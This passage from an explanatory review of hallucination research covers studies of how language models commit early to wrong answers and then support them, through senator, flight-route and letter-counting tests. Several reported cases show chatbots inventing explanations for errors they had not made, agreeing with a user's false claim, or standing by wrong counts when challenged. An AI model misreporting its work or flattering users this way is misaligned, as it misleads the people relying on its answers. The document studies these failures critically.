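Zhang and colleagues also wrote 500 harder questions that can't be answered with "Yes" or "No". In their example, the model has to say which of three states, North Carolina, Minnesota or Florida, have ever had a senator who went to Princeton. The correct answer is meant to be "none", though the wording suggests there is at least one. Even when told to think step by step, GPT-3.5 got 198 of these questions wrong and GPT-4 got 301 wrong. In separate checks, GPT-3.5 rejected its own claims in 120 of those cases and GPT-4 in 206. The researchers read the responses and found that the models were again committing to an answer too early.

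Some of the answers marked as errors may be correct. David Stone, a senator from North Carolina in the early 1800s, graduated from Princeton in 1788, so the correct answer to the sample question is not "none". It is hard to prove that no senator in a state's history attended a given college, and if the researchers missed others like Stone, they marked some correct answers as wrong.

A different task in the benchmark by Ravichander and colleagues suggests that a misleading question is not enough to produce the error. They asked models to describe meetings that could not have happened, such as one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. These prompts present the meeting as fact, whereas the senator questions only ask whether someone existed. Yet GPT-4 went along with almost none of the 1,500 prompts, GPT-3.5 with 4%, and OLMo, an open model from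 the Allen Institute for AI, with 66%.

At least two differences could explain why GPT-4 did so well on the meetings. The meeting prompts name both people, so the model only has to recall when they lived, while a senator question requires it to find the person. The meeting prompts also don't require the response to begin with "yes" or "no". Nobody has varied these two features separately, so it isn't clear which matters more.

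### Was the correct degree in the training data?

If a model had never seen where a senator studied, a false degree could be a simple gap in its knowledge. Ravichander and colleagues looked into this by searching large collections of training text. They took 500 cases for each of six open models (three versions of Llama 2, two of Llama 3, and OLMo) in which the model had credited a senator with the wrong college. They got the correct colleges from Wikidata, a public database, and sorted the errors into three types:

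- **Type A:** the collection includes a Wikipedia article that gives the senator's correct college.
- **Type B:** the senator's name appears in the same documents as the wrong college, and at least some of a sample of ten such documents support the false claim.
- **Type C:** the senator's name doesn't appear in any document with either the correct college or the wrong one.

An error can be both Type A and Type B, since a collection can contain the truth in one document and a falsehood in another. For the Llama models, the text collection commonly contained the correct college, which makes these errors Type A. The pattern was different when models wrote programs that relied on non-existent software packages. Of the 29 package names the larger Llama 3 model invented, 21 appeared in the text collection, often as the name of something else, such as a file in someone's own project.

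Meta has not disclosed the training data for Llama 2 or Llama 3, so Ravichander and colleagues searched C4, a public collection of web pages, as a likely source. If the Llama models did not train on C4, the results are weaker evidence about them. OLMo is the only model in the study whose developers have published its training data.

Even when the right text was searched, finding a fact in it doesn't show that the model learned it. A single Wikipedia article is a tiny part of a training set, and the model may have retained little of it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that training objectives would lead models to produce errors even if the training data contained none. A Type A error therefore doesn't need a special explanation such as rationalisation. A sample of ten documents also doesn't rule out a false statement in another document.

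The types also don't distinguish Hale's case from Smith's. If a collection contains Wikipedia articles with the correct colleges of both men, both errors are Type A, even though GPT-4 rejected one claim in the separate check and repeated the other. The search can show that the information was in the text, but researchers also have to question the model to find out whether it could have used it. Ravichander and colleagues did not run a separate check.

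### Which words bring up the false name?

In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) look in the prompt, rather than the training data, for the words that trigger a particular false output. In one of their examples, OLMo has to name a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". It tends to produce Elton John, who was not born there, because "successful singer" and "El" outweigh "born in New York". Adding a sentence about *The Lion King*, for which Elton John wrote songs, makes his name even more likely.

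A senator question may work the same way. "Senator" and "North Carolina" could be enough to bring up Willis Smith, and "Dartmouth" might have too little influence to prevent it. This is only an illustration, because their worked examples don't include a senator.

They call any selection of tokens from a text a *subsequence*, provided the tokens stay in their original order. The tokens don't have to be next to each other. The association between a subsequence s of the prompt and a false output o is

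$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \text{ appears in the response} \mid s \text{ appears in the prompt})}{P(o \text{ appears in the response})}$$

The value is zero if s does not affect how often the false output appears, and positive if s makes it more frequent. Nobody can calculate this over every possible prompt, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from 512 variants of the original question, in which they replace random tokens with similar ones. They first score each token of the question on its own, then build longer subsequences one token at a time, keeping the 20 best at each stage.

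To test the selected tokens, the researchers keep only those tokens, which make up half of the question, and fill the gaps in four ways, from random tokens to sentences written by ChatGPT. They then measure how often the model repeats the same false output. On the senator questions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters repeated it 42.9% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 30.1%. With the best of the older methods for finding influential words, the rates were 11.1% for Llama and 13.7% for OLMo.

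These figures could be misleading if a model named the same senator whatever the question. But the false output depends on particular words, since Llama gave it only 1.1% of the time when an older method chose which half of the question to keep. OLMo gave it 19.1% of the time even when random tokens filled all the gaps and the question no longer made sense.

Sun and colleagues chose the 100 questions on which the same false output recurred most often, so the rates for a typical senator question are probably lower. They also changed only the question, leaving in place the instruction to begin with "yes" or "no", and did not test how altering the model's own "Yes" would affect the name. Their results therefore bear on which senator a model names, while Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis is about why it names one at all. Both can be right, since an early "Yes" may lead the model to name a senator,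 and the most strongly associated words in the question may then determine which one.

Their paper also mentions the *reversal curse*, which may explain why GPT-4 could correct itself about Hale. Models learn associations in one direction and often fail to use them in the other. Biographies usually give a person's name before their college, and the separate check follows the same order. The original question reverses it, giving the college and asking for a person. GPT-4 could know that Hale went to Bowdoin and still be unable to search its knowledge for a senator from the University of Pennsylvania. If so, its "Yes" was a guess, but it had access to the knowledge it needed to reject the law school as soon as it had written Hale's name.

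Sun and colleagues also compared their results with OLMo's training data, about 400 million documents. For each trigger, they calculated how often documents containing it also contained the false output. This frequency was strongly correlated with how often the output returned in their tests (0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation covers all seven of their sets of questions, from software packages to senators, so it may partly reflect differences between the subjects. It still suggests that a false name can come from words that often occur together in the training data, even if no document makes the false claim.

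## Flight routes that include flights not on the list

GPT-4 may have credited Willis Smith with a Dartmouth degree because it had learned something false about him. Zhang and colleagues built a third test in which false information learned in training can't explain the errors. Each prompt lists twelve one-way flights between fourteen cities, states that the list is complete and that all flights are one-way, and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The cities have names like "City B", so no model can have learned about their airports in training. If a model's route includes a flight that isn't on the list, the model either misread the list or made up the flight.

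### A list with no route from B to E

In the example Zhang and colleagues give, the flights are F to K, H to A, B to F, N to H, B to M, N to G, M to J, G to L, H to E, G to C, M to I and F to D. The question is whether a series of flights goes from B to E.

Two flights leave B, one to F and one to M. A traveller can continue from F to K or D, and from M to J or I. No flights leave K, D, J or I, so a traveller from B can't reach E. Working backwards from E is quicker, because the only flight to E comes from H, the only flight to H comes from N, and no flight goes to N.

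All 500 questions have this structure, with different letters. The flights form two separate networks of seven cities, and each question starts at the first city of one network and ends at a final stop in the other. This prevents shortcuts such as answering "No" without tracing any route when no flight leaves the starting city.

The correct answer is always "No", so this is another one-sided test. If the questions had paired the two starting cities with final stops at random, about half of the answers would have been "Yes", because each starting city leads to four of the eight final stops. A model that answered by coin toss would get about half of the 500 questions wrong. The longest real route has only two flights, so these networks are probably too small to draw conclusions from the theorem about what a transformer can do in one pass.

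### GPT-4's flight from K to G

In another of the 500 questions, GPT-4 had to say whether a series of flights goes from F to I. It answered "Yes" and gave the route F to H, H to K, K to G, G to B, B to I.

Four of these five flights are on the list, but the one from K to G does not exist. It would connect two networks, one containing F, H and K and the other containing G, B and I. (The paper prints only ten of the twelve flights for this question, but the fixed structure shows that no flight leaves K.) When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 the list again in a new conversation and asked about a flight from K to G, it correctly replied that there was none.

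Once GPT-4 had answered "Yes", any route it gave had to include at least one flight that was not on the list. But it was clearly using the list, since it followed listed flights from F to a dead end at K and then the only listed route from G to I. It made up only the connection it needed, from K to G, much as it had added a law school to John P. Hale's otherwise accurate biography.

For the separate check, the researchers picked the flights out of each wrong answer by hand and asked the same model whether they were valid. The 2024 version of the paper covers the same models and dates for this task as for the other two.

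| Model and date | Wrong "Yes" answers, out of 500 | Wrong answers whose flights the model later rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), spring 2023 | 410 | 396 (97%) |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 442 | 417 (94%) |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 487 | 474 (97%) |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 485 | 464 (96%) |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 381 | 356 (93%) |

In separate checks, ChatGPT rejected 97% of its false routes but only 37% of its false factors. This difference would make sense if it was checking each claim, because finding a line in a list is much easier than dividing a four-digit number. If it had said "No" every time, the two rates would have been about the same. The flight check would still be more convincing if it had included some real flights. Only 12 of the 182 possible flights between fourteen cities exist, so a model that hadn't looked at the list would usually be right to guess "No".

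Raising the temperature made little difference on any of the three tasks. ChatGPT's total fell from 902 errors in 1,500 questions to about 875, and GPT-4's from 1,251 to about 1,230. On the flight questions alone, GPT-4 made 442 errors at the lowest setting and 437 at the highest. Beam search didn't help Llama-2 overall either, because the model made fewer errors on primes but more on senators.

### When the models reasoned first

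Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" to every question and read the responses by hand. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 500 for each task.

| Model | Prompt | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Question only | 410 | 339 | 153 |
| ChatGPT | Step by step | 139 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Question only | 442 | 374 | 435 |
| GPT-4 | Step by step | 21 | 37 | 0 |
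| Llama-2-70B-chat | Question only | 487 | 248 | 265 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Step by step | 436 | 367 | 200 |

Asking for steps greatly reduced the errors of the two OpenAI models. GPT-4 had the same list of flights both times, so if misreading it had caused most of the 442 errors, many of them should have remained when the model was asked for steps, but only 21 did. The same instruction did not help Llama-2, whose total went from 1,000 errors to 1,003.

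Most of the errors that remained still contained a claim that the model rejected in a separate check. For GPT-4, this was true of 20 of the 21 flight errors and 35 of the 37 prime errors. The paper reports the average of these two rates, 94.9%, but this covers only 58 errors. Across all three tasks, reasoning first reduced the number of GPT-4's wrong answers with snowballed claims from 1,086 to 55.

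ChatGPT's average, by contrast, is misleadingly low. ChatGPT rejected its own claims in 123 of its 139 flight errors and in neither of its two prime errors. The published average of 44.25% gives the two prime errors as much weight as the 139 flight errors. Pooling all 141 errors gives 87%.

In a harder version of the flight test, each question covers three pairs of cities. Even with the step-by-step instruction, GPT-3.5 got 491 of 500 questions wrong and GPT-4 got 200 wrong. If one wrong pair makes the whole response wrong, three independent attempts at the error rates in the table would give about 62% wrong responses for GPT-3.5 and 12% for GPT-4. The actual figures were 98% and 40%. OpenAI may have updated the models between the two tests, so the comparison is rough. As with the harder senator questions, the researchers found that the models gave answers before working through the steps.

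### A false step inside the reasoning

When a model writes out its steps, it has more places to commit to a claim too early. In the third step of one flight response, ChatGPT states that there are flights from city E to N, B and C. The list has only two flights from E, and neither goes to C. In the fourth step, ChatGPT concludes that only the flight from E to C could lead to the destination, M.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the invented flight to ChatGPT writing "three" before it named the flights. After naming the two real ones, it added another to match the total. Each city in this dataset has either two departing flights or none, so three could not have been right. In a separate conversation, ChatGPT correctly rejected the flight from E to C.

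The model made up this flight before giving its final answer, so the flight wasn't invented to defend a "Yes". It fits an earlier statement in the reasoning, and the model treats it as a fact in the next step. The researchers also found responses that reached the correct answer through invalid steps, so counting only wrong answers underestimates how often the reasoning went wrong.

### Misread lists in newer models

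Newer models built to reason also invent connections, though apparently from a different cause. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One version of their puzzle lists every friendship among eight people going to a party. The model has to decide whether each person can wear one of four shirt colours without any two friends wearing the same one. Another version presents the same problem as a network of numbered points.

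Most of the wrong answers called a solvable puzzle impossible, and many of these included a friendship or link that wasn't on the list. In 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 errors of this kind on the numbered version, the puzzle would have been impossible if the invented links had existed. For Grok 3 Mini at its low-effort setting, this was true of only 17 of 143 such errors.

An invented link could cause a model to answer "impossible", or the model could invent it afterwards to defend that answer. To test which happened, Heyman and Zylberberg wrote new solvable puzzles that would become impossible if a link were added between the last two people or points on the list, where models most often invented one. Almost every model had a higher error rate on these than on similar puzzles chosen without this condition. The false link therefore seems to have come first and produced the wrong answer. By the definition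 used here, that is a factual error about the prompt, not a rationalisation.

The same explanation probably accounts for few of GPT-4's invented flights, given how many errors disappeared when it reasoned first. But an invented connection in a model's explanation doesn't by itself show whether the model invented it before or after reaching its answer. The problem was already rare in the best systems of early 2025. At their highest effort settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in 2,500 attempts at the numbered version, and two and five errors respectively on the version about friends.

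*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) describes a test closer to the flight questions. Its prompts state which people can contact which others, and the model has to say whether a message can get from one person to another. Some questions have an unbroken chain of contacts and others have one link missing, so the correct answer varies, which avoids a weakness of the flight questions. If a model answers "Yes" to a broken chain, the researchers know which link it must have assumed and ask about that link in a follow-up question.

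### How one false claim affects the next

The flight from E to C in ChatGPT's reasoning followed from a false count just before it. The ratios that Chakrabarti found for consecutive unsupported claims, mentioned in connection with the prime test, are relative risks:

$$RR = \frac{P(U_{j+1} \mid U_j)}{P(U_{j+1} \mid S_j)}$$

U<sub>j</sub> means that claim number j in the response is unsupported, and S<sub>j</sub> that it is supported, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the previous claim makes no difference. These are the results for four sizes of Qwen3 model, in responses that contain both kinds of claim:

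| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The last column suggests a more modest reading than Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models "snowball mistakes faster". In models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, an unsupported claim raises the chance of another by about 20 percentage points, whatever the model's size. The ratio keeps rising because larger models make fewer unsupported claims to begin with, so the same 20 points is a larger proportional increase. The smallest model starts at 74% and has little room to get worse.

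The same caution applies to the finding that larger models deteriorate more over the course of a response. On one set of questions, the share of unsupported claims from the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 11% at the start of a response to roughly 28% at the end, a relative increase of about 150%. The smallest model's share rose from 63% to roughly 72%, a relative increase of 14%. The large model was still far more accurate at the end of a response than the small one was at the start.

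Chakrabarti's result about uncertainty doesn't depend on the choice between ratios and differences. When a model begins its first unsupported claim, its entropy rises sharply, meaning that many next tokens seem possible. According to a fitted curve, half of that rise is gone in less than one token. The spread in the model's disagreement with a stronger model takes three to five tokens to fall by half. The two can fall at different rates because, for example, a model that has written "University of Penn" can predict "sylvania" with near certainty, whether or not the senator studied there.

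This makes the later claims in a sequence harder to detect. Semantic entropy, a common detection method, samples several versions of a claim and measures how much their meanings differ. Its score was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in a response, and the later claims were nearly four times as numerous. Chakrabarti ran the models with their reasoning mode off and didn't test questions that include source text, so the figures may not apply to flight lists or chains of thought.

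A false claim can also lead to others when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and inserting a different wrong fact reduced it just as much.

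Some of that drop was bound to happen, because the researchers had selected answers that already contained further errors, and almost any change could have removed some of them. More importantly, the models gave the correct answer in only 2 of the 111 cases when asked separately. Sadi and colleagues therefore reject the idea that an early mistake had kept these models from giving correct answers they could otherwise have given. That idea remains plausible for the flight questions because the prompt contained the complete list of flights.

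### False statements that the model did not make

Several recent studies insert the error into the text themselves, which lets them control what the error is but changes what they measure. *PHRBENCH* (2026) adds a false premise, such as a misreported condition of the problem, to the prompts for 460 questions about chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 7.7 points lower than when the added text was true.

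The benchmark also records how each model handled the premise. GPT-5.2 accepted it in 41% of responses, worked around it without comment in 55% and corrected it in 4%. The largest Qwen3 model corrected it in 39%, the highest rate of any model. Models that corrected the premise didn't always answer correctly. Eleven of the 18 models corrected the premise and answered correctly in fewer than 10% of their responses, and the highest rate for doing both was 24.91%.

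A model that accepts such a premise hasn't given an answer yet, so it has none of its own to defend. It may be deferring to the user, or treating the premise as part of the problem, as people do with exam questions. GPT-4's flight from K to G contradicted the prompt, whereas the false premises in this benchmark are part of the prompt. The results therefore show how well models resist misinformation from others, and a model could do that well and still rationalise its own mistakes.

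*PHRBENCH* also reports that larger models lose more accuracy, but it measures the loss in absolute differences, which create the same kind of problem that ratios did for Chakrabarti. The smallest Qwen2.5 model fell 4.0 points from 24.6%, and the largest fell 8.0 points from 52.2%, so they lost similar shares of their original accuracy, about 16% and 15%.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem along with a failed attempt at it. A language model had written the attempt, so the test came closer to a model's own errors. They told the models to check the attempt before solving the problem afresh. On hard questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, still fell from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 88.75% to 88.13%.

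They also used a puzzle in which the player has to combine four numbers to make 24, because the structures of two solutions can be compared directly. After seeing a failed attempt, models produced solutions that resembled it more closely than their unprompted solutions did, even when the prompt stated that the attempt was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B also did much worse than usual when it had correctly identified the mistake itself. A model can evidently recognise an error and still be influenced by it, which fits with GPT-4 rejecting flights that it had just used.

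*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found a similar gap in large models. They almost perfectly identified irrelevant thoughts as unhelpful when asked about them, but often failed to recover when researchers inserted such thoughts into their reasoning in the middle of a problem.

The evidence on whether reasoning protects a model from its own earlier mistakes is mixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models working through long tasks make more errors after seeing their own previous errors, but that Qwen3 models do not when their reasoning mode is on. But Cheng and colleagues found large drops in Qwen3 models even when they were reasoning. The tasks may explain the difference, since a wrong answer to an earlier step is easier to set aside than a plausible but failed solution to the current problem. *Amplified Does Not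 Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks requiring step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models, though on a set of visual puzzles they recovered from only 23% of detected failures.

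## Counts that come with a wrong list

One invented flight was enough to support a wrong "Yes", but to support a wrong number, a model has to list that many items. Ravichander and colleagues test this in HALOGEN's numerical task, where the model gives a number and then the items it counted. It has to count the members of a familiar list whose names meet a condition about a letter, such as the planets whose names contain the letter e.

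The three conditions are that the name contains the letter, starts with it or ends with it. With 13 lists and 26 letters, that makes 13 × 3 × 26 = 1,014 questions. But the paper's appendix names 14 lists, including the days of the week, the chemical elements and the US presidents. Fourteen lists would make 1,092 questions, so the appendix probably names one too many.

The 1,014 questions cover every letter, so many of them must have the answer zero. For instance, no planet's name contains a z, and none starts with a B. By a hand count, 50 of the 78 questions about the eight planets have the answer zero. If a model gives any other number for these, every item it lists will be wrong, just as every senator it could name in the earlier test was wrong.

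### Scoring a number and its list

To score a response, Ravichander and colleagues use a language model, Llama-2-70B, to extract the number and the listed items. A program then compares each of them with the correct answer. The number counts as one item, so a response with four planets has five items to check. The share of false items in a response y is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|P_y|}\sum_{p \in P_y} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ is false}]$$

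where P<sub>y</sub> is the set of checked items and the bracket is 1 for a false item and 0 for a true one. The *hallucination score* is the average of f(y) over all the questions the model answered. The *response ratio* is the share of questions it answered at all. The *utility score* combines the two by averaging 1 − f(y) over all questions, with a zero for each one the model declined. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered 90% of the questions with a hallucination score of 0.75, so its utility score was about 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.22.

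Ravichander and colleagues use the response "4: Earth, Mars, Venus, Neptune", to a question about how many planets have an e in their names, to show Llama-2-70B how to extract items, so it isn't a reply from one of the models they tested. The correct answer is five: Mercury, Venus, Earth, Jupiter and Neptune. Two of the five checked items, the number 4 and Mars, are false, which gives a score of 0.4. Leaving out Mercury and Jupiter doesn't affect the score, except that it may have contributed to the wrong number. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure whether a response is complete.

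We would expect a rationalisation to include an item like Mars, because it brings the list up to four. Mars could also be a spelling mistake, and the benchmark has no separate check to help distinguish the two.

Small changes to the example show what else the score misses:

| Response | False items | Score | Does the list match the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: Earth, Mars, Venus, Neptune | 4, Mars | 0.40 | Yes |
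| 3: Earth, Venus, Neptune | 3 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 4: Earth, Venus, Neptune | 4 | 0.25 | No |
| 5: Earth, Venus, Neptune | none | 0 | No |

The second and third responses get the same score, although only the third contradicts itself. The last response gets a perfect score even though its list has two fewer planets than the number it states. Padding a list to reach a wrong number is a different error from stating a number and then giving a list that doesn't match it, but HALOGEN does not separately measure how often the number and the list disagree.

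### Scores for models of 2023 and 2024

GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination score of the 14 models, at 0.63. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, scored 0.65 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.66. Alpaca 7B, an early open model, had the highest score, at 0.94. The models all date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores describe an older generation.

The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is too small to mean much. Of the 7,362 checkable items GPT-4 produced, 4,699 (64%) were false, compared with 3,160 of 5,157 (61%) for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 does slightly worse when each item has equal weight, although it does slightly better when the rate is averaged over responses.

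Questions whose answer is zero also affect how to read these figures. A program that always replied "0" and listed nothing would be right on 50 of the 78 planet questions and score 0.36 on that list. It would do worse on long lists such as the countries of the world, where few letters are missing. The published scores don't separate questions whose answer is zero from the rest, so a score of 0.63 could come from padding real lists, inventing lists where nothing qualifies, or both.

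Another task in the benchmark uses the same lists, but the user supplies the number. One of its 1,084 prompts asks for two continents that contain the letter v, and there are none. The prompt tells the model to reply "no response" if it can't answer. GPT-4 still gave a list for 39% of these prompts, and on average 65% of the items in those lists were false. Mixtral gave a list for 81%. The models hadn't already stated a number themselves, so a request for a certain number of items can be enough to produce false ones.

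### Why letters are difficult

A person looking for an e in "Neptune" can see each letter, but a language model receives tokens, which often cover several letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the standard example, in which GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned how many each token contains. The paper tested GPT-4o on counting the r's in 7,790 English words and found that it often failed.

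The most common method for choosing tokens is *byte-pair encoding*, which selects them by how often they occur, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. It doesn't directly use spelling, syllables or meaning. A model can still learn spellings from its training data, where people spell words out, rhyme them and correct each other's typing.

Tokens are only part of the explanation, though. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of four to ten letters. When asked how often a given letter appears, GPT-4o was right 89% of the time and the average model 77%. Accuracy barely correlated with the number of tokens (−0.05 on average), which one might not expect if splitting words into tokens were the main cause of the errors. It correlated more strongly with the length of the word (−0.21) and with how many times the letter appeared (−0.31). However, all seven models read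 tokens, so these correlations can't show how well a model that reads single letters would have done.

Accuracy can also depend on which letter is being counted. In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), models counted b's more accurately than a's, even when the input was formatted to separate the letters. The suggested reason is that a model's internal representation of a common letter such as *a* carries more information about language, which interferes with counting.

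These small errors are more likely to affect an answer when the question covers a long list. Suppose a model correctly judges whether a name contains a given letter 99% of the time, and that its errors are independent. It would get all eight planets right 92% of the time, but all fifty US states only 61% of the time.

### What goes wrong when the number comes first

In the numerical task, as in the flight questions, the model has to give its result before it has had room to work it out, which here means checking every name on the list and adding up the matches.

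*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports an example of wrong counts given without a list. The prompt asks how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and requires a number with no commentary. The correct answer is one, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3".

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, examined the internal states of small open models as they gave such immediate answers. They used 10,000 letter-counting questions, with correct answers split evenly among one, two and three. The models did little better than chance, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal states could identify the correct count, and the last few layers made the correct answer less likely. The classifier's success doesn't prove that the models could use this information, but it suggests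 that the first number can be wrong for reasons other than not knowing the spelling.

Models make similar errors when spelling doesn't matter. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on lists of three to fifteen items, asking only how many items there were. On lists of common words, accuracy ranged from 30% to 86%. In one set, a Qwen model counted every ten-item list correctly but only 5% of the eleven-item lists, because it tended to replace odd numbers with even ones. When the models were wrong, a classifier could still find the true count in their internal states 85% to 96% of the time. All seven models did better on lists of random strings, which take about four times as many tokens per item, than on lists of common words.

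A model that tends to give even numbers may answer "12" when only eleven items qualify. If it then has to list the items, a list that matches its answer needs one item too many. Ait Hou and colleagues didn't ask for a list after the number, so they didn't test whether the models would add an extra item.

In a public example from autumn 2025, ChatGPT struggled to support a number it had already given. Users asked it whether any team in the NFL, the American football league, has a name that doesn't end in s. Every team's name ends in s. According to Landymore's *ChatGPT Has a Stroke When You Ask It This Specific Question*, a report for the news site Futurism, ChatGPT answered that there are two. It then named the Miami Dolphins and the Green Bay Packers and noted that both end in s. It tried and rejected other teams, promised the correct answer "for real this time", and again gave two teams.

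In this case, ChatGPT checked each item as it wrote it and dropped the false ones, but it kept the number. In other users' conversations, it eventually reached the correct answer. Landymore suggests that OpenAI's system had sent the question to a lightweight model instead of its reasoning model, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

### GPT-5 and the states with an R

Twenty-one US states have an r in their names. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a reporter asked ChatGPT how many there were. It correctly answered 21, but its list included Illinois, Massachusetts and Minnesota, which have no r, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine*. If the list had 21 entries, it must also have left out three states that belonged there.

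When the reporter asked why Minnesota was on the list, ChatGPT admitted the mistake and changed the total to 20. This replaced a correct total with a wrong one, because ChatGPT based the new number on the list, which had other mistakes.

The reporter then claimed that Vermont has no r. ChatGPT, which had just defended Vermont, now agreed, explaining that it had had a "phantom letter" moment in which "my brain swore" there was an r. Vermont does have an r, so ChatGPT had invented an explanation for a mistake it hadn't made. This explanation fits the definition of a rationalisation well, except that the answer it defends came from the user. ChatGPT also dropped Oregon, which brought the total down to 18. It never agreed that Alaska has an r, however hard the reporter pushed, and spelled the name out letter by letter.

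Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the same question with 34 and no list. When asked for one, it gave 22 states, the correct 21 and Wyoming, and did not add another twelve to match its first answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that 40 states have an r, then introduced a list of the "10 states" without the letter t, having apparently switched letters. Ten is consistent with a count of 40 out of 50, but the list had 27 states.

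A reporter published these individual conversations because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. They do show that the number can affect the list, the list can affect the number, or neither may affect the other.

### Do current models' counts agree with their lists?

Recent models do much better at counting letters when they can reason first. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B made no errors in its 200 valid responses about random strings in *SyntaxBench* (2026). For English text, its counts were too high by an average of 0.07.

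Systems that answer without reasoning first still make mistakes. In September 2026 a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". It said three, spelled the word correctly with all four e's, and concluded, "Those are three e's." It stood by this answer when the user repeatedly challenged it. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that an OpenAI employee later explained that voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question on to a stronger one. Because the spelling was correct, a listener could have found the error by counting the e's.

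The most detailed study of whether counts match lists uses pictures instead of names. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) showed models 50 computer-generated scenes, each with 121 to 200 shapes of five types. The models had to list every shape with its position and state how many there were of each type. In one response, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 shapes correctly but stated counts that added up to 188.

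GPT-6.1 wrote a perfect list for 20 of the 50 scenes but stated the wrong counts for 19 of those. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a perfect list for 39 scenes and got the counts wrong in all of them. When Shi and colleagues instead had a program count the entries in the same lists, the error fell by 71% to 84% for these two models. The stated total and the list agreed much more closely on photographs with only one type of object.

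By the definition used here, an accurate list beside a wrong number is poor evidence of rationalisation, because the model hasn't changed the list to match the number. Shi and colleagues originally expected models to treat an early number as a quota, so they supplied a count and measured how the length of the list changed. On the computer-generated scenes, raising the count by 100 lengthened the lists of GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 by less than half an entry. On photographs, raising it by ten added about two entries. On the crowded scenes, the lists from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash grew by more than the count did, but many of them were already broken, with repeated positions and missing labels.

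How much a number affects the list therefore varies greatly with the model and the task. The effect seems to be weak when the model can reliably produce the list from its context. In HALOGEN's task the model has to recall the names and their spellings, so a number may affect the list more, but nobody has run the quota test on those questions.

Asking for the list first also made the lists more accurate. GPT-6.1's lists had 39% fewer errors than when the prompt asked for the counts first, and Sonnet 5.5's had 92% fewer. Some of that gain may have come from other changes, since the list-first prompt also told the models to scan row by row and to use specific names for the shapes.

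A model can list the items first and still get the total wrong. In an example from *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, ChatGPT counted the e's in the opening sentence of the Declaration of Independence word by word. It gave a total of 56, but its counts for the individual words added up to 55, and the sentence has 50.

For short lists, however, even small models can do this well. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), two small models with their reasoning modes off had to find up to ten cities and their scores in a long passage, list them in order and then state the total. Qwen3-8B got everything right, including the match between list and total, in 297 of 300 cases, and Gemma-4-E4B did so in 229.

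The benefit of listing items first depends on whether the model can identify them. *GeoScope* (2026) tested a small vision model on counting objects in aerial photographs, and listing the objects first was not significantly more accurate than answering directly. With 11 to 20 objects in view, listing first made the model miss more of them, and 24 of the 240 responses contained no usable number.

It also helps if the items have different names. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count rows of identical symbols. The typical model was reliable up to about 50 symbols, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 up to 317. Turning reasoning on made no difference to the median across 77 models that allowed both settings. Their explanation is that a note such as "37 so far" is useless if nothing marks the 37th symbol. Planets and states don't have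 this problem, because in a list such as "Mercury, Venus, Earth" the last name marks the model's place.

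## Arithmetic answers whose explanation does not match the calculation

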